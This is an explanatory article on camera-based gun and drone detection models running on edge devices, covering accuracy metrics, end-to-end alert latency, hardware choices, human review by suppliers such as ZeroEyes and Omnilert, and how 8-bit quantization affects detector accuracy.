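# Camera-based threat detection on edge devices: speed, reliability and testing before use

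## What is a camera-based threat classifier, and why run it near the camera?

A camera-based threat classifier is a computer vision model that predicts whether camera images show something dangerous, such as a drawn gun, a drone or an armoured vehicle. When it detects a threat, the system around it sends an alert. A guard may then call the police, for example, or software may lock a school's doors.

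Many of these systems run the model on an edge device, a computer at or near the camera, instead of in a distant data centre. *Efficient Detection Framework Adaptation for Edge Computing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual engineering reasons: faster responses, less video sent over the network, and greater reliability. The drawback is that the edge device is a small computer and can only run a small model.

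The best-documented civilian use is detecting visible guns with a building's existing security cameras. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, the main suppliers are Omnilert, VOLT AI and ZeroEyes, and their customers include schools, universities, hospitals and some public transit systems. These products find only guns that the camera can see, so they do not replace a metal detector.

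A second use is detecting drones at places such as airports, prisons and military bases. A distant drone covers very few pixels and can look much like a bird, so operators often pair the camera with radar or radio receivers, which detect an object that the camera then helps to identify. Armed forces also use vision models to recognise military vehicles, often from the air. In military use, the edge device may have to fly with the camera on a limited battery, and an opponent may be jamming the radio link to any larger computer.

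Walk-through entrance scanners, such as those Evolv sells to schools, sense objects with electromagnetic fields instead of a camera. Their buyers face the same testing problem, since a school cannot easily tell from a supplier's claims how many weapons a scanner will miss. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv had advertised its detection ability deceptively, and Undark reports that a 2024 settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims.

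### One image, from camera to alert

A camera in a school corridor might produce 15 images (frames) a second, each 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Software usually shrinks each frame to the fixed size the model accepts, commonly 640 pixels across. At that width, an object that was 45 pixels wide shrinks to 15 and loses much of its detail.

This is one reason why suppliers give a minimum size. ZeroEyes' rule of thumb is that an object must fill at least 0.1% of the frame, or about 45 by 45 pixels in this corridor. Eagle Eye Networks' *Best Practices for Eagle Eye Gun Detection* (2025), a guide for installers of a competing product, sets the minimum at 50 by 50 pixels and limits the width of the camera's view to about 10 metres. An existing camera that was mounted to watch a whole car park may therefore be poorly suited to threat detection, whichever model is used.

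The shrunken frame goes to the detector, which draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object it finds and labels it with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector often draws several boxes around the same object, so a clean-up step keeps the one with the highest score. An image classifier in the narrow sense, by contrast, gives one label to the whole picture ("gun" or "no gun").

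ZeroEyes first built its detector with Faster R-CNN models, which propose regions of the image and then classify each one, and later moved to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, according to Vision Systems Design's *PA Transit Authority to Deploy AI Gun Detection System* (2023). YOLO models predict boxes and classes in a single pass. This generally takes less computing, which is why they are common on small hardware.

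The system then discards every detection that scores below a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms (alerts when there is no threat) but makes the system miss more real threats. The score is not necessarily a probability, so fewer than nine in ten detections that score 0.9 may be correct. The best threshold depends on what happens after a detection. ZeroEyes prioritizes detection over avoiding false alarms because its analysts check every image before anyone else is told. A system that locked doors without such a check would have reason to use a higher threshold.

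Some products then apply a second stage, which can be another model that examines only the flagged images or a rule that compares several frames. Omnilert's *What is visual gun detection* describes software that finds a person, searches for a firearm close to that person's body, and then follows the object over successive frames to check that its position and movement fit a gun in a hand. The software also recognises dozens of harmless objects, such as phones and hand tools, to rule them out. "Threat classifier" means the detector plus any second stage.

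The remaining detections usually go to human review, where a person checks the image before anyone passes on the alert or acts on it. Reviewers can see only a small fraction of the images. Intel's product sheet *Automated Optical AI Firearm Detection* gives ZeroEyes' image volume as over three billion a day, or roughly 35,000 a second.

Human review is also optional in some products. Actuate (2026) sells it as an additional service. Omnilert's integration with Genetec's video management software lets the customer choose whether alarms start before human verification, after it, or both (Genetec, *Omnilert Gun Detect*). Two schools with the same software can therefore have quite different safeguards.

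### Precision, recall and mAP

Testers score a detector by running it on images in which people have already drawn the correct boxes. They usually compare a predicted box with a correct one using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. A predicted box commonly needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as a match.

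This test is stricter than it sounds for small objects. If the detector's box and the correct box are both 50 by 50 pixels, and the detector's is 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 2,000 of the 3,000 pixels they cover together. That is an IoU of 0.67, which passes. If the detector's box is also 10 pixels too low, the IoU falls to 0.47, and the result counts as both a miss and a false detection even though the detector found the gun.

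Once the testers have a matching rule, they count the results. The invented figures below show one detector's results at three confidence thresholds, on one set of test images containing 100 guns.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False detections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 72 | 28 | 8 | 90% | 72% |

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, or hits divided by the total of hits and false detections. Recall is the share of real threats that the detector finds, or hits divided by the total of hits and misses. All three rows describe the same model, so a supplier can make it look better by quoting only the precision from the bottom row or only the recall from the top row.

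An accuracy figure given without further detail is even harder to interpret. Actuate advertises 99% accuracy. The textbook definition of accuracy is the share of all images that a model labels correctly. By that definition, a model that never reports a gun also reaches 99% on a set where one image in a hundred shows a gun.

Researchers usually compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP). They vary the threshold, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve as the average precision for one class of object. They then average over all classes and, in the most common version, over ten IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. This lets them rank models without choosing a threshold. But a school or an army unit has to choose one to use a detector, and two detectors with equal mAP can perform differently at the chosen threshold.

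All of these scores count boxes in single images, but the user cares about incidents. A gun in view for three seconds at 15 frames a second appears in 45 frames, and the system may need to detect it in only a few of them. So a recall of 90% per frame does not mean that one gunman in ten goes unnoticed. The 45 frames are not independent chances, though, because neighbouring frames share the same light, angle and distance, and a detector that fails on one will often fail on the next.

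### Training, validation and test data

Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's internal numbers, the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training or where to put the threshold, and the test set to take a final measurement on images that played no part in either step. This separation is easy to break with video. If frames from one clip end up in both the training and test sets, the test partly measures how well the model has memorised that clip, and the score is too high.

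Even a clean test set covers only the conditions in which it was collected. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use, such as a new camera type, a darker corridor or winter clothing. ZeroEyes co-founder Tim Sulzer told Vision Systems Design that the company began by collecting pictures from the web but soon found that it needed data from the environment where the model would work.

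The validation gap is the difference between what the tests before use showed and what users are told or assume the system can do. "Validation" has a wider sense here than in "validation set". Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how successful or valid they are in the real world. Wu and colleagues make a similar complaint about edge detectors more broadly, saying that developers test them mainly on general or synthetic datasets and seldom on real industrial tasks.

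### Where the model runs

The model can run inside the camera, on a chip such as Ambarella's CVflow. Video then does not have to leave the device, which is good for privacy, and detection continues if the network fails. But the chip has to run on a few watts, and upgrading it can mean replacing the camera. Most gun-detection suppliers promise to work with the cameras a customer already owns, so they have to run the model somewhere else.

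The next step up is a small module or computer next to the camera. Macnica (2025), a distributor of such parts, names NVIDIA's Jetson and the Hailo-8 among the chips that have made this practical, and lists faster response, lower bandwidth use, better privacy and more control as its advantages. This arrangement suits drones, vehicles and places without a fixed connection. *ZeroEyes Releases Off Network AI Gun Detection Solution* (Jacobs, 2026) describes a version of ZeroEyes' product for compact computers mounted on trailers, vehicles and light poles. It filters and stores data locally but still sends images of suspected guns to the company's operations centre for review. If the connection fails completely, the computer can still detect guns, but no reviewer will see the images.

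A server in the building can handle many cameras, runs on mains power and can be small. Omnilert (2024) announced a 3.6-kilogram appliance with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics card, priced at $1,500, that takes up to 55 video streams. In another release, Omnilert says a single consumer graphics card can process 55 streams at 15 frames a second each. That comes to 825 frames a second, or about 1.2 milliseconds of computing per frame, which is too little for a very large model. Capacity differs a lot between products. The box that Eagle Eye Networks specifies connects 20 cameras but can run gun detection on only five of them.

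A classifier that runs in the cloud can use a far bigger model, and the supplier can update it for every customer at once. Actuate's *Fast, Easy Integration* describes a gun-detection service that runs entirely in the cloud, with no hardware on site. But uploading video takes a lot of bandwidth. Eagle Eye Networks tells installers to allow at least 8 megabits per second for each camera. Baltimore County in Maryland has connected more than 7,000 cameras in about 165 schools to its gun-detection system. At 8 megabits per second per camera, an average school there would have to upload about 340 megabits per second, all day. Actuate advertises very low bandwidth use, which a cloud service can only achieve by sending fewer, smaller or more heavily compressed images.

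Some products sold as edge systems, such as Eagle Eye's gun detector, run partly in the cloud. A small model on site examines the video continuously. When it flags a possible gun, the device sends the relevant video to a model in the company's cloud, which Security Today's *Eagle Eye Networks Launches AI Camera Gun Detection* (2025) describes as very large. If that model also detects a gun, a human reviewer looks at the clip. The design makes sense because the small model only has to avoid missing guns, and the large one can remove most of its false alarms. However, every alert depends on the internet connection, and Eagle Eye Networks warns that a saturated connection can delay alerts.

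### How Omnilert and ZeroEyes arrange their services

Omnilert runs its detection software on one or more servers at the customer's site. In a release about schools in Sarasota County, Florida, the company says live video never leaves the school premises. The software does send out alerts, each of which can include a full image, an enlarged detail and a short clip from just before and after the detection. The customer decides during set-up who receives them, such as a principal, a security room or Omnilert's monitoring staff.

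Baltimore County uses two layers of review. Omnilert's staff check each alert that meets the threshold and pass on those that seem to need attention (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and only validated alerts should go to the police, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Other administrators receive the same notifications for information only, which mattered when police handcuffed a student at Kenwood High School in October 2025.

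Maryland's Inspector General for Education looked at how much each layer removes. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce about 400 alerts to the district and fewer than four calls to the police. Some of the flags that did not lead to a call were not software errors, because they showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

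ZeroEyes, based in Pennsylvania, sends every detection to its own staff at the ZeroEyes Operations Center, where military and law enforcement veterans review it around the clock. In the version for small sites, the centre receives still images rather than video, according to ZeroEyes' *FAQs*. The company's *Professional Services Agreement* with the City of Hobbs, New Mexico, leaves the decision to send an alert to the operator's sole discretion. If there is reasonable cause to conclude that the image shows someone with a weapon, the operator alerts the city's designated users. Otherwise, the operator only logs the image. ZeroEyes advertises that the process takes three to five seconds.

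It is harder to establish where ZeroEyes' model runs. In one version of a page for customers, ZeroEyes says it installs the system on their premises. In another version, *Frequently Asked Questions*, it offers both cloud and on-premise installations. The City of Hobbs contract covers a "cloud-based platform" and on-site equipment that sends images to the operator. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that a Florida school district also calls its ZeroEyes service cloud-based. These descriptions may well be compatible, if "cloud" refers to the review and alerting service and the detector runs on site. But a buyer who needs the system to keep working through a network failure would have to ask ZeroEyes about the particular installation.

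## How fast must the system be, and where does the time go?

How fast a system has to be depends on what happens after a detection. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second through a camera view that is 50 metres wide at that distance. The drone is in view for 2.5 seconds. A system that only has to warn a guard can use most of that time, but one that has to keep a motorised camera pointed at the drone has much less. If the camera is steered by output that is 150 milliseconds old, it will point three metres behind the drone, which is ten times the width of a 30-centimetre drone.

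A gun alert has to keep up with slower events, which unfold over minutes. An FBI study found that 44 of the 64 shootings whose length it could establish ended within five minutes, according to ABC13's *Active-Shooter Cases Spike at a 'Troubling' Rate*. Of those 44, 23 ended within two minutes, as Active Response Training notes. A longer count by the FBI and ALERRT, a police training centre at Texas State University, found that 58% of 597 attacks between 2000 and 2024 ended before the police arrived, according to figures published by the City of Madison.

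Figures for police response vary a lot. For attacks at schools in 2024, Campus Safety's *FBI: Active Shooter Incidents Down 50% in 2024* gives an average response of 1 minute 48 seconds and an average duration of 3 minutes 18 seconds. There were only four such attacks, and three of the shooters killed themselves before the police arrived, so one longer incident may have raised the average duration. In an earlier analysis, Blair, Nichols and colleagues found that police took three minutes on average to arrive and several more to find and stop the shooter. Actuate's marketing page *Response Time Matters* gives averages of 12.5 and 18 minutes and states that the response usually takes much longer than the attack. In the 2024 school figures, the average response was far shorter than that, and also shorter than the average attack.

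An alert saves the time that would otherwise pass before someone calls for help. Suppose a person carries a rifle through a corridor for 20 seconds before firing, and the first emergency call comes 30 seconds after the first shot. A system that alerts the police 10 seconds after the rifle comes into view reaches them 40 seconds before that call. Cutting 0.2 seconds from each run of the model barely changes that, unless the system has to run the model many times before it sends an alert.

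### From the camera to the police

The table combines measurements from several systems with a supplier's advertised review time, so no single product has all of these delays.

| Step | Time | What makes it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next frame | 0–67 ms at 15 frames a second | A lower frame rate |
| Compressing, sending and decoding video | Roughly 80–300 ms over a network | Wi-Fi, buffering in the camera |
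| Resizing the image | 4–16 ms | A slow main processor |
| Running the model | 6–118 ms | Old hardware, larger images |
| Removing duplicate boxes | 2–184 ms | Models that output thousands of boxes |
| Confirming over five frames | 0.5–1.2 s | Few processed frames per second |
| Human review | 3–5 s, as advertised | Other images in the queue |
| Police response | 108 s on average (schools, 2024) | Distance, late or unclear information |

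The camera must first collect light, which takes longer in a dark corridor and can blur a moving hand. A network camera then compresses the video, and the edge device has to decode it before the model can start. *UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing* (2025) reports 80 to 120 ms for sending video from a drone over Wi-Fi and 22 to 35 ms for processing it. In *FlyPose* (2026), a test of human pose detection on a flying drone, frames from a network camera reached the processor about 300 ms after the event. The researchers say this delay appeared only at the start of the stream and that a simpler camera connection would reduce it.

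Published timings often leave out the time it takes to get images from the camera to the computer. *Project SCOUT* (2026), which describes an interceptor drone, gives a latency subtotal that excludes the time spent running the camera's software and transferring images. This step can be much faster when the camera is wired directly to the computer. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) lists 6 ms for capture and decoding, out of a total of 57 ms on a Raspberry Pi 5.

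Resizing an image can take longer than running the model on it. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) reports that preparing an image took about 6 ms and classifying it took 1.4 ms on a Jetson Orin Nano, a current small computer from NVIDIA.

### Five detectors on a Jetson Nano

In 2026, researchers timed five small YOLO models on a Jetson Nano, an NVIDIA board from 2019. They trained all five on the same 4,252 images of pistols, knives and harmless objects that people hold in a similar way, such as phones and wallets. On 857 test images the models performed much alike, with precision between 88% and 92% and recall between 87% and 92%. The researchers then ran each model on live video of a pistol, a phone and a wallet. These are the times for the pistol, in milliseconds per frame:

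| Model | Resizing | Model | Clean-up | Total | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8s | 15 | 105 | 181 | 301 | 3.3 |
| YOLOv9s | 15 | 116 | 184 | 315 | 3.1 |
| YOLOv10s | 15 | 113 | 2 | 130 | 7.4 |
| YOLO11s | 15 | 107 | 180 | 302 | 3.3 |
| YOLO26s | 16 | 107 | 2 | 126 | 7.7 |

Across all three scenes, the five models themselves took between 105 and 118 ms, but the total time was about 125 to 130 ms for two of them and 296 to 315 ms for the other three. A buyer who compared only the model times would miss this difference.

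The difference comes from the clean-up step, which removes duplicate boxes. For a 640-pixel image, YOLOv8 outputs 8,400 candidate boxes, which the software has to filter, sort and check for overlap. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 are trained to output a single box per object, which leaves very little to clean up.

All five models detected the pistol. YOLOv8s reported a weapon three times when the camera was pointed at a phone, and YOLO26s did so twice when it was pointed at a wallet. These counts are too small to rank the models by false alarms.

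The three slower models probably don't always need 175 to 184 ms for clean-up. In *SDG-Track*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran YOLO11n, a smaller relative of YOLO11s that needs the same clean-up, on a Jetson Orin Nano. They processed full 1,920 by 1,080 frames at 22.6 a second, including decoding and tracking. At that rate, no step that handles one frame at a time can have taken more than about 44 ms. Clean-up on the older board was therefore probably slow because of its processor and the software the researchers ran on it.

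Software affects speed even on the same board. *Eagle* (2023), a study of motorised cameras, reports that the older YOLOv5s took 218 ms on a Jetson Nano. Converting the model with TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for adapting a model to a particular chip, and storing its numbers in 16 bits reduced this to 86 ms.

### Newer hardware and larger images

Current boards are much faster. Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues (*Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*, 2026) ran YOLO26s on a Jetson Orin Nano Super to detect fruit. The model took 6.2 ms per image, or 13 to 15 ms with resizing and clean-up, compared with 107 and 126 ms for the same type of model on the Jetson Nano. Without the TensorRT software, the new board needed 37 to 38 ms, so a supplier's choice of software can make the same computer more than twice as fast.

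Designers use some of the recent gains in speed to detect smaller objects. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) describes a detector for drone images with an extra output layer for small objects. The detector takes 41 ms on an Orin Nano, compared with 31 ms for the standard YOLOv10n.

Larger images take longer to process. In Wen and colleagues' tests, YOLO11s processed 99.9 frames a second at 640 by 640 pixels but only 15.5 at 1,920 by 1,080, which has five times as many pixels. They wanted the larger images to keep distant drones from shrinking to about 3 pixels. Their preprint still contains a paragraph of placeholder text, but a slowdown of this size is plausible.

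Wen and colleagues also compared a small and a large detector on full-size frames. With the small one, the tracker ran at 22.6 frames a second but placed the drone within 20 pixels of its true position in only 41% of frames. With the large one, it did so in 92% of frames but ran at only 6.1 frames a second. The team then ran the large detector about every 150 ms and, in between, used a faster method that follows the movement of small patches of the image. This gave 35 position updates a second, more than with either detector alone, and placed the drone within 20 pixels in 89% of frames.

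### Waiting for several frames to agree

Many systems wait for several positive frames before sending an alert, because a phone can briefly look like a pistol. If the rule is five positive frames in a row, the fifth comes four frame intervals after the first, which takes 1.2 seconds at 3.3 frames a second and 0.5 seconds at 7.7.

The system also has to finish the frame it is working on when the gun appears, and then process the fifth positive frame. YOLOv8s on the Jetson Nano would need 1.5 to 1.8 seconds from the gun's appearance to the confirmed detection, and YOLO26s would need 0.65 to 0.8 seconds. The difference of about 0.18 seconds per frame adds up to roughly one second.

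The delay grows when the model misses the gun in some frames. If it detects the gun in 90% of frames, and frames are independent, it needs about seven frames on average to get five detections in a row. At 70%, it needs between 16 and 17, which takes nearly five seconds at 3.3 frames a second and about two at 7.7. Real frames are not independent, so a gun at an awkward angle may never produce five detections in a row. A more tolerant rule, such as three of the last five frames, reduces this problem but allows more false alarms.

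A slow detector can also miss a brief threat. A gun that is visible for one second appears in three or four frames at 3.3 frames a second, so a five-frame rule will never trigger. At 7.7 frames a second, the gun appears in seven or eight.

The same thing happens outside vision, in the voice-controlled drone that *Normalise or condition?* (2026) describes. Its neural networks run in 1.2 to 1.5 ms on a Jetson, but the system waits for the same result from two successive 100 ms windows, so the delay is about 200 ms whichever network it uses.

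### Frames per second and worst-case delay

Suppliers often describe speed in frames per second, which measures throughput, the number of results the system produces each second. Latency is the time one frame takes to get through the system. A video system can have high throughput even when latency is long, because it can work on several frames at once, decoding one while it runs the detector on another.

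Dimitrovski and colleagues measured both frame rate and delay. Their complete system, which also tracked and counted the fruit, processed 45 to 54 frames a second, or about one every 20 ms, but each frame took 122 to 158 ms to go from the decoder to the final result. Detection, tracking and counting took only 32 to 40 ms of that. Most of the rest was probably decoding and waiting in queues between steps. The researchers fed in frames as fast as the system could take them, so the queues may be shorter with a live camera.

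Averages also hide slow frames, which can occur when a crowded scene gives the tracker more to do or a busy network has to resend lost data. These delays matter most when a system has little time to spare. *EventRadar* (2026) describes a drone finder whose sensor records changes in brightness instead of whole frames. The system has 100 ms to process each batch of data before the next arrives, and its more accurate method runs close to that limit on a Jetson Orin, so even a small slowdown could make it fall behind.

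A useful test gives a high percentile as well as the average. When Dimitrovski and colleagues fed in video at 30 frames a second, results came out every 33 ms on average, and 99% of the gaps between results were shorter than about 40 ms. That is very steady, but the three clips had only 101, 103 and 322 frames, so the longest lasted about 11 seconds, while a security system runs for months.

### Several cameras, heat and power

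One edge device often has to serve several cameras. *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Analytics on Edge-Cloud Fabrics for City-Scale Camera Networks* (2026) describes how Jetson boards do this. A dedicated circuit decodes the video streams, and the software groups frames from different cameras into a batch, which the model processes in one run. Batching raises throughput, but the first frame in a batch has to wait for the others.

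At 45 to 54 frames a second, a device like the one in the fruit study could handle about three cameras at 15 frames a second, or nine at five frames a second. A five-frame rule would take 0.27 seconds with three cameras and 0.8 seconds with nine. On the old Jetson Nano, four cameras sharing YOLOv8s would get less than one frame a second each, and the same rule would take nearly five seconds. A supplier could still truthfully say that the Nano supports four cameras, so buyers should ask how many frames per second the model examines from each camera when all are connected.

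Power is another limit. The Orin Nano Super drew about 6 watts when idle and 8 to 10 watts while running the full video system. At 10 watts, a solar-powered trailer has to supply 240 watt-hours a day for the computer, plus whatever the camera and radio use. On a drone, powering the computer shortens the flight time.

Nearly all of that power turns into heat. When a chip gets too hot, it lowers its clock speed to prevent damage, and every frame then takes longer. Dimitrovski and colleagues recorded at most 54°C in their single-image tests, with fixed cooling. A sealed box on a light pole in summer is harder to cool, and a test of a few seconds or minutes would not reveal the slowdown.

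Moving the model from the edge device to a data centre removes the device's heat and power limits but adds network delay. *A Performance Analysis of You Only Look Once Models* (2025) compares the two options for drones. The cloud processed images quickly, but communication delays hindered real-time use.

### Scoring a detector against the present

Ordinary benchmarks ignore delay. They compare a detector's boxes with the correct boxes for the same frame, even if the detector took a second to produce them. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a stricter test, now called streaming evaluation. At each moment, the test compares the system's most recent finished output with the objects' current positions. If the system is still processing a newer frame, the test uses its boxes from an earlier one.

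On driving video at 30 frames a second, an accurate detector that took 700 ms per frame scored an average precision of 38.0 in the ordinary test and 6.2 in the streaming test. A much faster detector, which took about 31 ms, scored 6.0 in the streaming test because it worked on images shrunk to a fifth of their width and missed most small objects. The best single detector in the streaming test took 57 ms and scored 12.0.

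Li and colleagues then improved the system around the detector. They found that waiting briefly for a new frame is sometimes better than starting immediately on an old one. Scheduling frames this way raised the score to 13.0. Predicting each object's movement, so that the system reports its estimated current position, raised it to 16.7. Because prediction made up for some of the delay, the team could use a slower detector with larger images, which raised the score to 17.8. They calculated that even with unlimited processors, the score would reach only 20.3.

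These experiments used a desktop graphics card from 2017, and current hardware would lose less accuracy. The camera was also on a moving car, so objects shifted across the image faster than they would for a fixed camera in a corridor. *Bend the Clock* (2026) describes later models, starting with StreamYOLO, that were trained to predict future bounding boxes directly.

Delay can also change which system is best. *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 combinations of detector and tracker on 122-megapixel drone images, which take several seconds each to process. A large detector won the ordinary test, which ignores delay, with a score of 54.5 for tracking cars. In the streaming test, which counts delay, it took 18 seconds and its score fell to 21.9. A much smaller detector with the same tracker took six seconds, scored 51.6 in the ordinary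 test, and came first in the streaming test with 26.3. Someone relying on an ordinary benchmark could therefore choose the wrong drone tracker, although the effect will be smaller with smaller images.

A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 7.5 metres in five seconds and may have left the camera's view by the time anyone reads a gun alert. Responders need to know where the person is now, so later images or detections from other cameras are more useful than a precise bounding box in the first frame.

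### What "within seconds" covers

To interpret a claim such as ZeroEyes' advertised three to five seconds, a buyer needs to know when the measurement starts and stops. It could start when the gun comes into view, when the model first detects it, or when a reviewer opens the image. It could stop when the reviewer presses a button or when a guard's phone rings.

If the five seconds are measured from when the gun comes into view, a slow system could meet that target, but with little time to spare. With YOLOv8s on a Jetson Nano, video transport and five-frame confirmation would take about two seconds, leaving about three to send the image, review it and deliver the alert. A current board would leave nearly all of the five seconds for those steps.

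Images can also queue for human review. Suppose one reviewer needs four seconds per image and images arrive at random. If the reviewer is busy half of the time, an image waits two seconds on average before review starts. At 80% busy the average wait is eight seconds, and at 95% it is 38. For a fixed review time S and a busy share ρ, the average wait is ρS / [2(1 − ρ)]. Waits are shorter at a centre with many reviewers, because whoever is free can take the next image. But flagged images can arrive in bunches, for example when a school play uses prop guns, and the waits are then longer than the formula predicts. An average review time measured on a quiet day is a poor guide to these delays.

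After the review, someone still has to call the police, and a dispatcher has to send them. In Baltimore County, district staff also check the alert before anyone calls the police. None of the studies above timed the whole process. A school could do so by telling the police in advance, having someone carry a replica gun past a camera with a clock in view, and noting when each person receives the alert. It would have to repeat the test at busy times and with every camera connected, and record the slowest result as well as the average.

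## What does shrinking a model to fit the device do to its reliability?

Developers usually shrink a detector before installing it on an edge device, most often through quantization, which uses fewer bits to store and compute the model's numbers. Going from 32 bits to 16 hardly affects accuracy in most tests. Going to 8 bits cuts the model to about a quarter of its 32-bit size, but the effect on accuracy ranges from a loss of a fraction of a percentage point to near-total failure.

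### How 8-bit quantization works

A trained detector contains millions of fixed numbers, called weights. As it processes an image, it combines them with the pixel values to calculate further numbers, called activations, which differ from image to image. Normally both are 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can be extremely small or extremely large. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, for example 0 to 255, so the software needs a rule for converting between the two:

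real value ≈ scale × (integer − zero point)

The scale is the difference in real value between one integer and the next, and the zero point is the integer that stands for a real value of 0. To store a number, the software divides it by the scale, rounds the result and adds the zero point. If the answer falls outside 0 to 255, the software clips it to the nearer end of that range.

The scale is the range of real values divided by 255. The software can read the range of the weights directly from the model. To find the range of the activations, it runs the model on calibration images, usually 100 to about 1,000 without labels, and records the values in each layer.

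Suppose one layer's activations range from −1.0 to 4.1 on the calibration images. Then someone adds an image with strong glare, which produces a single activation of 50.

| | Without the outlier | With the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Range | −1.0 to 4.1 | −1.0 to 50.0 |
| Scale | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Zero point | 50 | 5 |
| 0.52 is stored as | 76 (read back as 0.52) | 8 (read back as 0.60) |
| 0.68 is stored as | 84 (read back as 0.68) | 8 (read back as 0.60) |
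| 50.0 is stored as | 255 (read back as 4.1) | 255 (read back as 50.0) |

With the wider range, 0.52 and 0.68 become the same number. If later layers used that difference to tell a pistol from a phone, they no longer can. The software could keep the narrow range and clip the outlier instead, which is harmless if the outlier is only glare.

Sometimes the large values matter, though. *Moving Like a Human* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) describes a small detector that finds people in drone video. The part that predicts box sizes occasionally outputs a large value, for a person close to the camera. The software's default calibration method smoothed the range with a moving average, so the quantized model clipped those values. Its average precision, at a lenient IoU requirement of 0.25, fell from 0.702 before quantization to 0.361, with no error message. Calibrating with the true minimum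 and maximum gave a score of 0.694 with the same weights. More calibration images would probably not have helped. In a variant of the model, increasing the calibration set from 40 short clips to 100 lowered the score from 0.274 to 0.228, because each batch pulled the average back towards the usual values.

Accuracy also depends on how many numbers share one scale. Le, Szczepanski and Poreba (2026), in *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers*, found a layer that combined several groups of activations with very different ranges. Quantizing only that layer, with one scale for all the groups, cut the mAP of their largest model from 50.8 to 37.6. Giving each group its own scale raised it to 49.1.

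### A deployment that lost nine-tenths of its accuracy

In *A Controlled Benchmark of Edge AI Accelerators for Traffic Object Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Shrestha (2026) ran one detector, EfficientDet-Lite2, on several boards. It was trained to find seven classes of object in BDD100K, a set of varied road scenes. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the same 8-bit model scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.229 on a Google Coral board and 0.228 on a Khadas VIM3. These boards use unrelated chips and software, so the similar scores show that conversion can preserve a model's accuracy.

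The same network scored 0.240 on an ordinary processor but 0.023 on the third board, an AMD Kria KV260. This board uses an FPGA, a chip with circuits that engineers can reconfigure.

The KV260's software allows only one scale for all the weights in a layer, and that scale must be a power of two, such as 1/32 or 1/64, so that the chip can multiply by shifting bits. This works poorly for EfficientDet, which saves computing by using filters that each handle a single channel of the data. The weights in different channels can have very different ranges. In Shrestha's illustration, they reach ±2.0 in one channel and only ±0.02 in another. A step of 1/64 suits the large weights but leaves the small ones with three possible values: −1/64, 0 and 1/64.

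Shrestha traced the collapse to the classification head, the layers that decide what each object is. Calibrating with 50, 200 and 500 images gave scores of 0.000, 0.022 and 0.023, so a lack of calibration images was not the main problem. Correcting an unusually large offset there also barely helped. An earlier study ran a detector with ordinary filters on the same kind of chip without a collapse. The explanation is convincing, although Shrestha did not confirm it by retraining the model for the coarser numbers. The board's software also does not support a separate scale for each channel.

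In the thesis, the KV260's speed of 2.98 frames a second comes from the FPGA, while its main accuracy figure, an mAP of 0.240, comes from the ordinary processor. Shrestha explains this, but a comparison table that listed the two figures together would describe a system that nobody has run.

### Training that anticipates the rounding

Shrestha quantized the detector after training, which is quick and needs no labelled images. The alternative, quantization-aware training, simulates the rounding during training. In each step, the software rounds the weights and activations as the device will, measures the resulting error, and adjusts the original unrounded weights. A tiny change in a number usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the software ignores the rounding when it calculates the adjustments. Over many steps, the weights move to values where rounding does less harm. Calibration still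 matters, because Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned their drone detector this way and it still lost nearly half of its accuracy when they calibrated it with the moving average.

Jabbar, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of Real-Time Object Detection on Edge Devices via Lightweight CNN Architectures*, compared both methods for five small detectors on a Jetson Nano. These are their mAP scores, in percent, on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object:

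| Model | 32 bits | 8 bits, after training | 8 bits, quantization-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-MobileNetV2 | 40.1 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| SSD-Lite-MobileNetV3 | 41.5 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| YOLOv5s | 46.2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| EfficientDet-D0 | 42.8 | 40.1 | 42.0 |
| NanoDet-m | 38.5 | 37.4 | 38.2 |

Quantization-aware training reduced the losses from between 1.1 and 3.2 points to between 0.3 and 0.9. I would be cautious about the details.

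Jabbar and colleagues report that 8-bit models ran about three times faster on the Jetson Nano, but according to Shrestha, that board's graphics processor has no fast way to do 8-bit arithmetic. Jabbar and colleagues also took their calibration images from the 5,000 images they used for testing. They say the two sets did not overlap, but also that they tested on all 5,000.

Retraining recovered less in Le and colleagues' experiments, where every calculation in the model had to use integers. Their three models lost between 4.8 and 6.8 points on COCO when quantized after training, and quantization-aware training recovered less than half of the loss.

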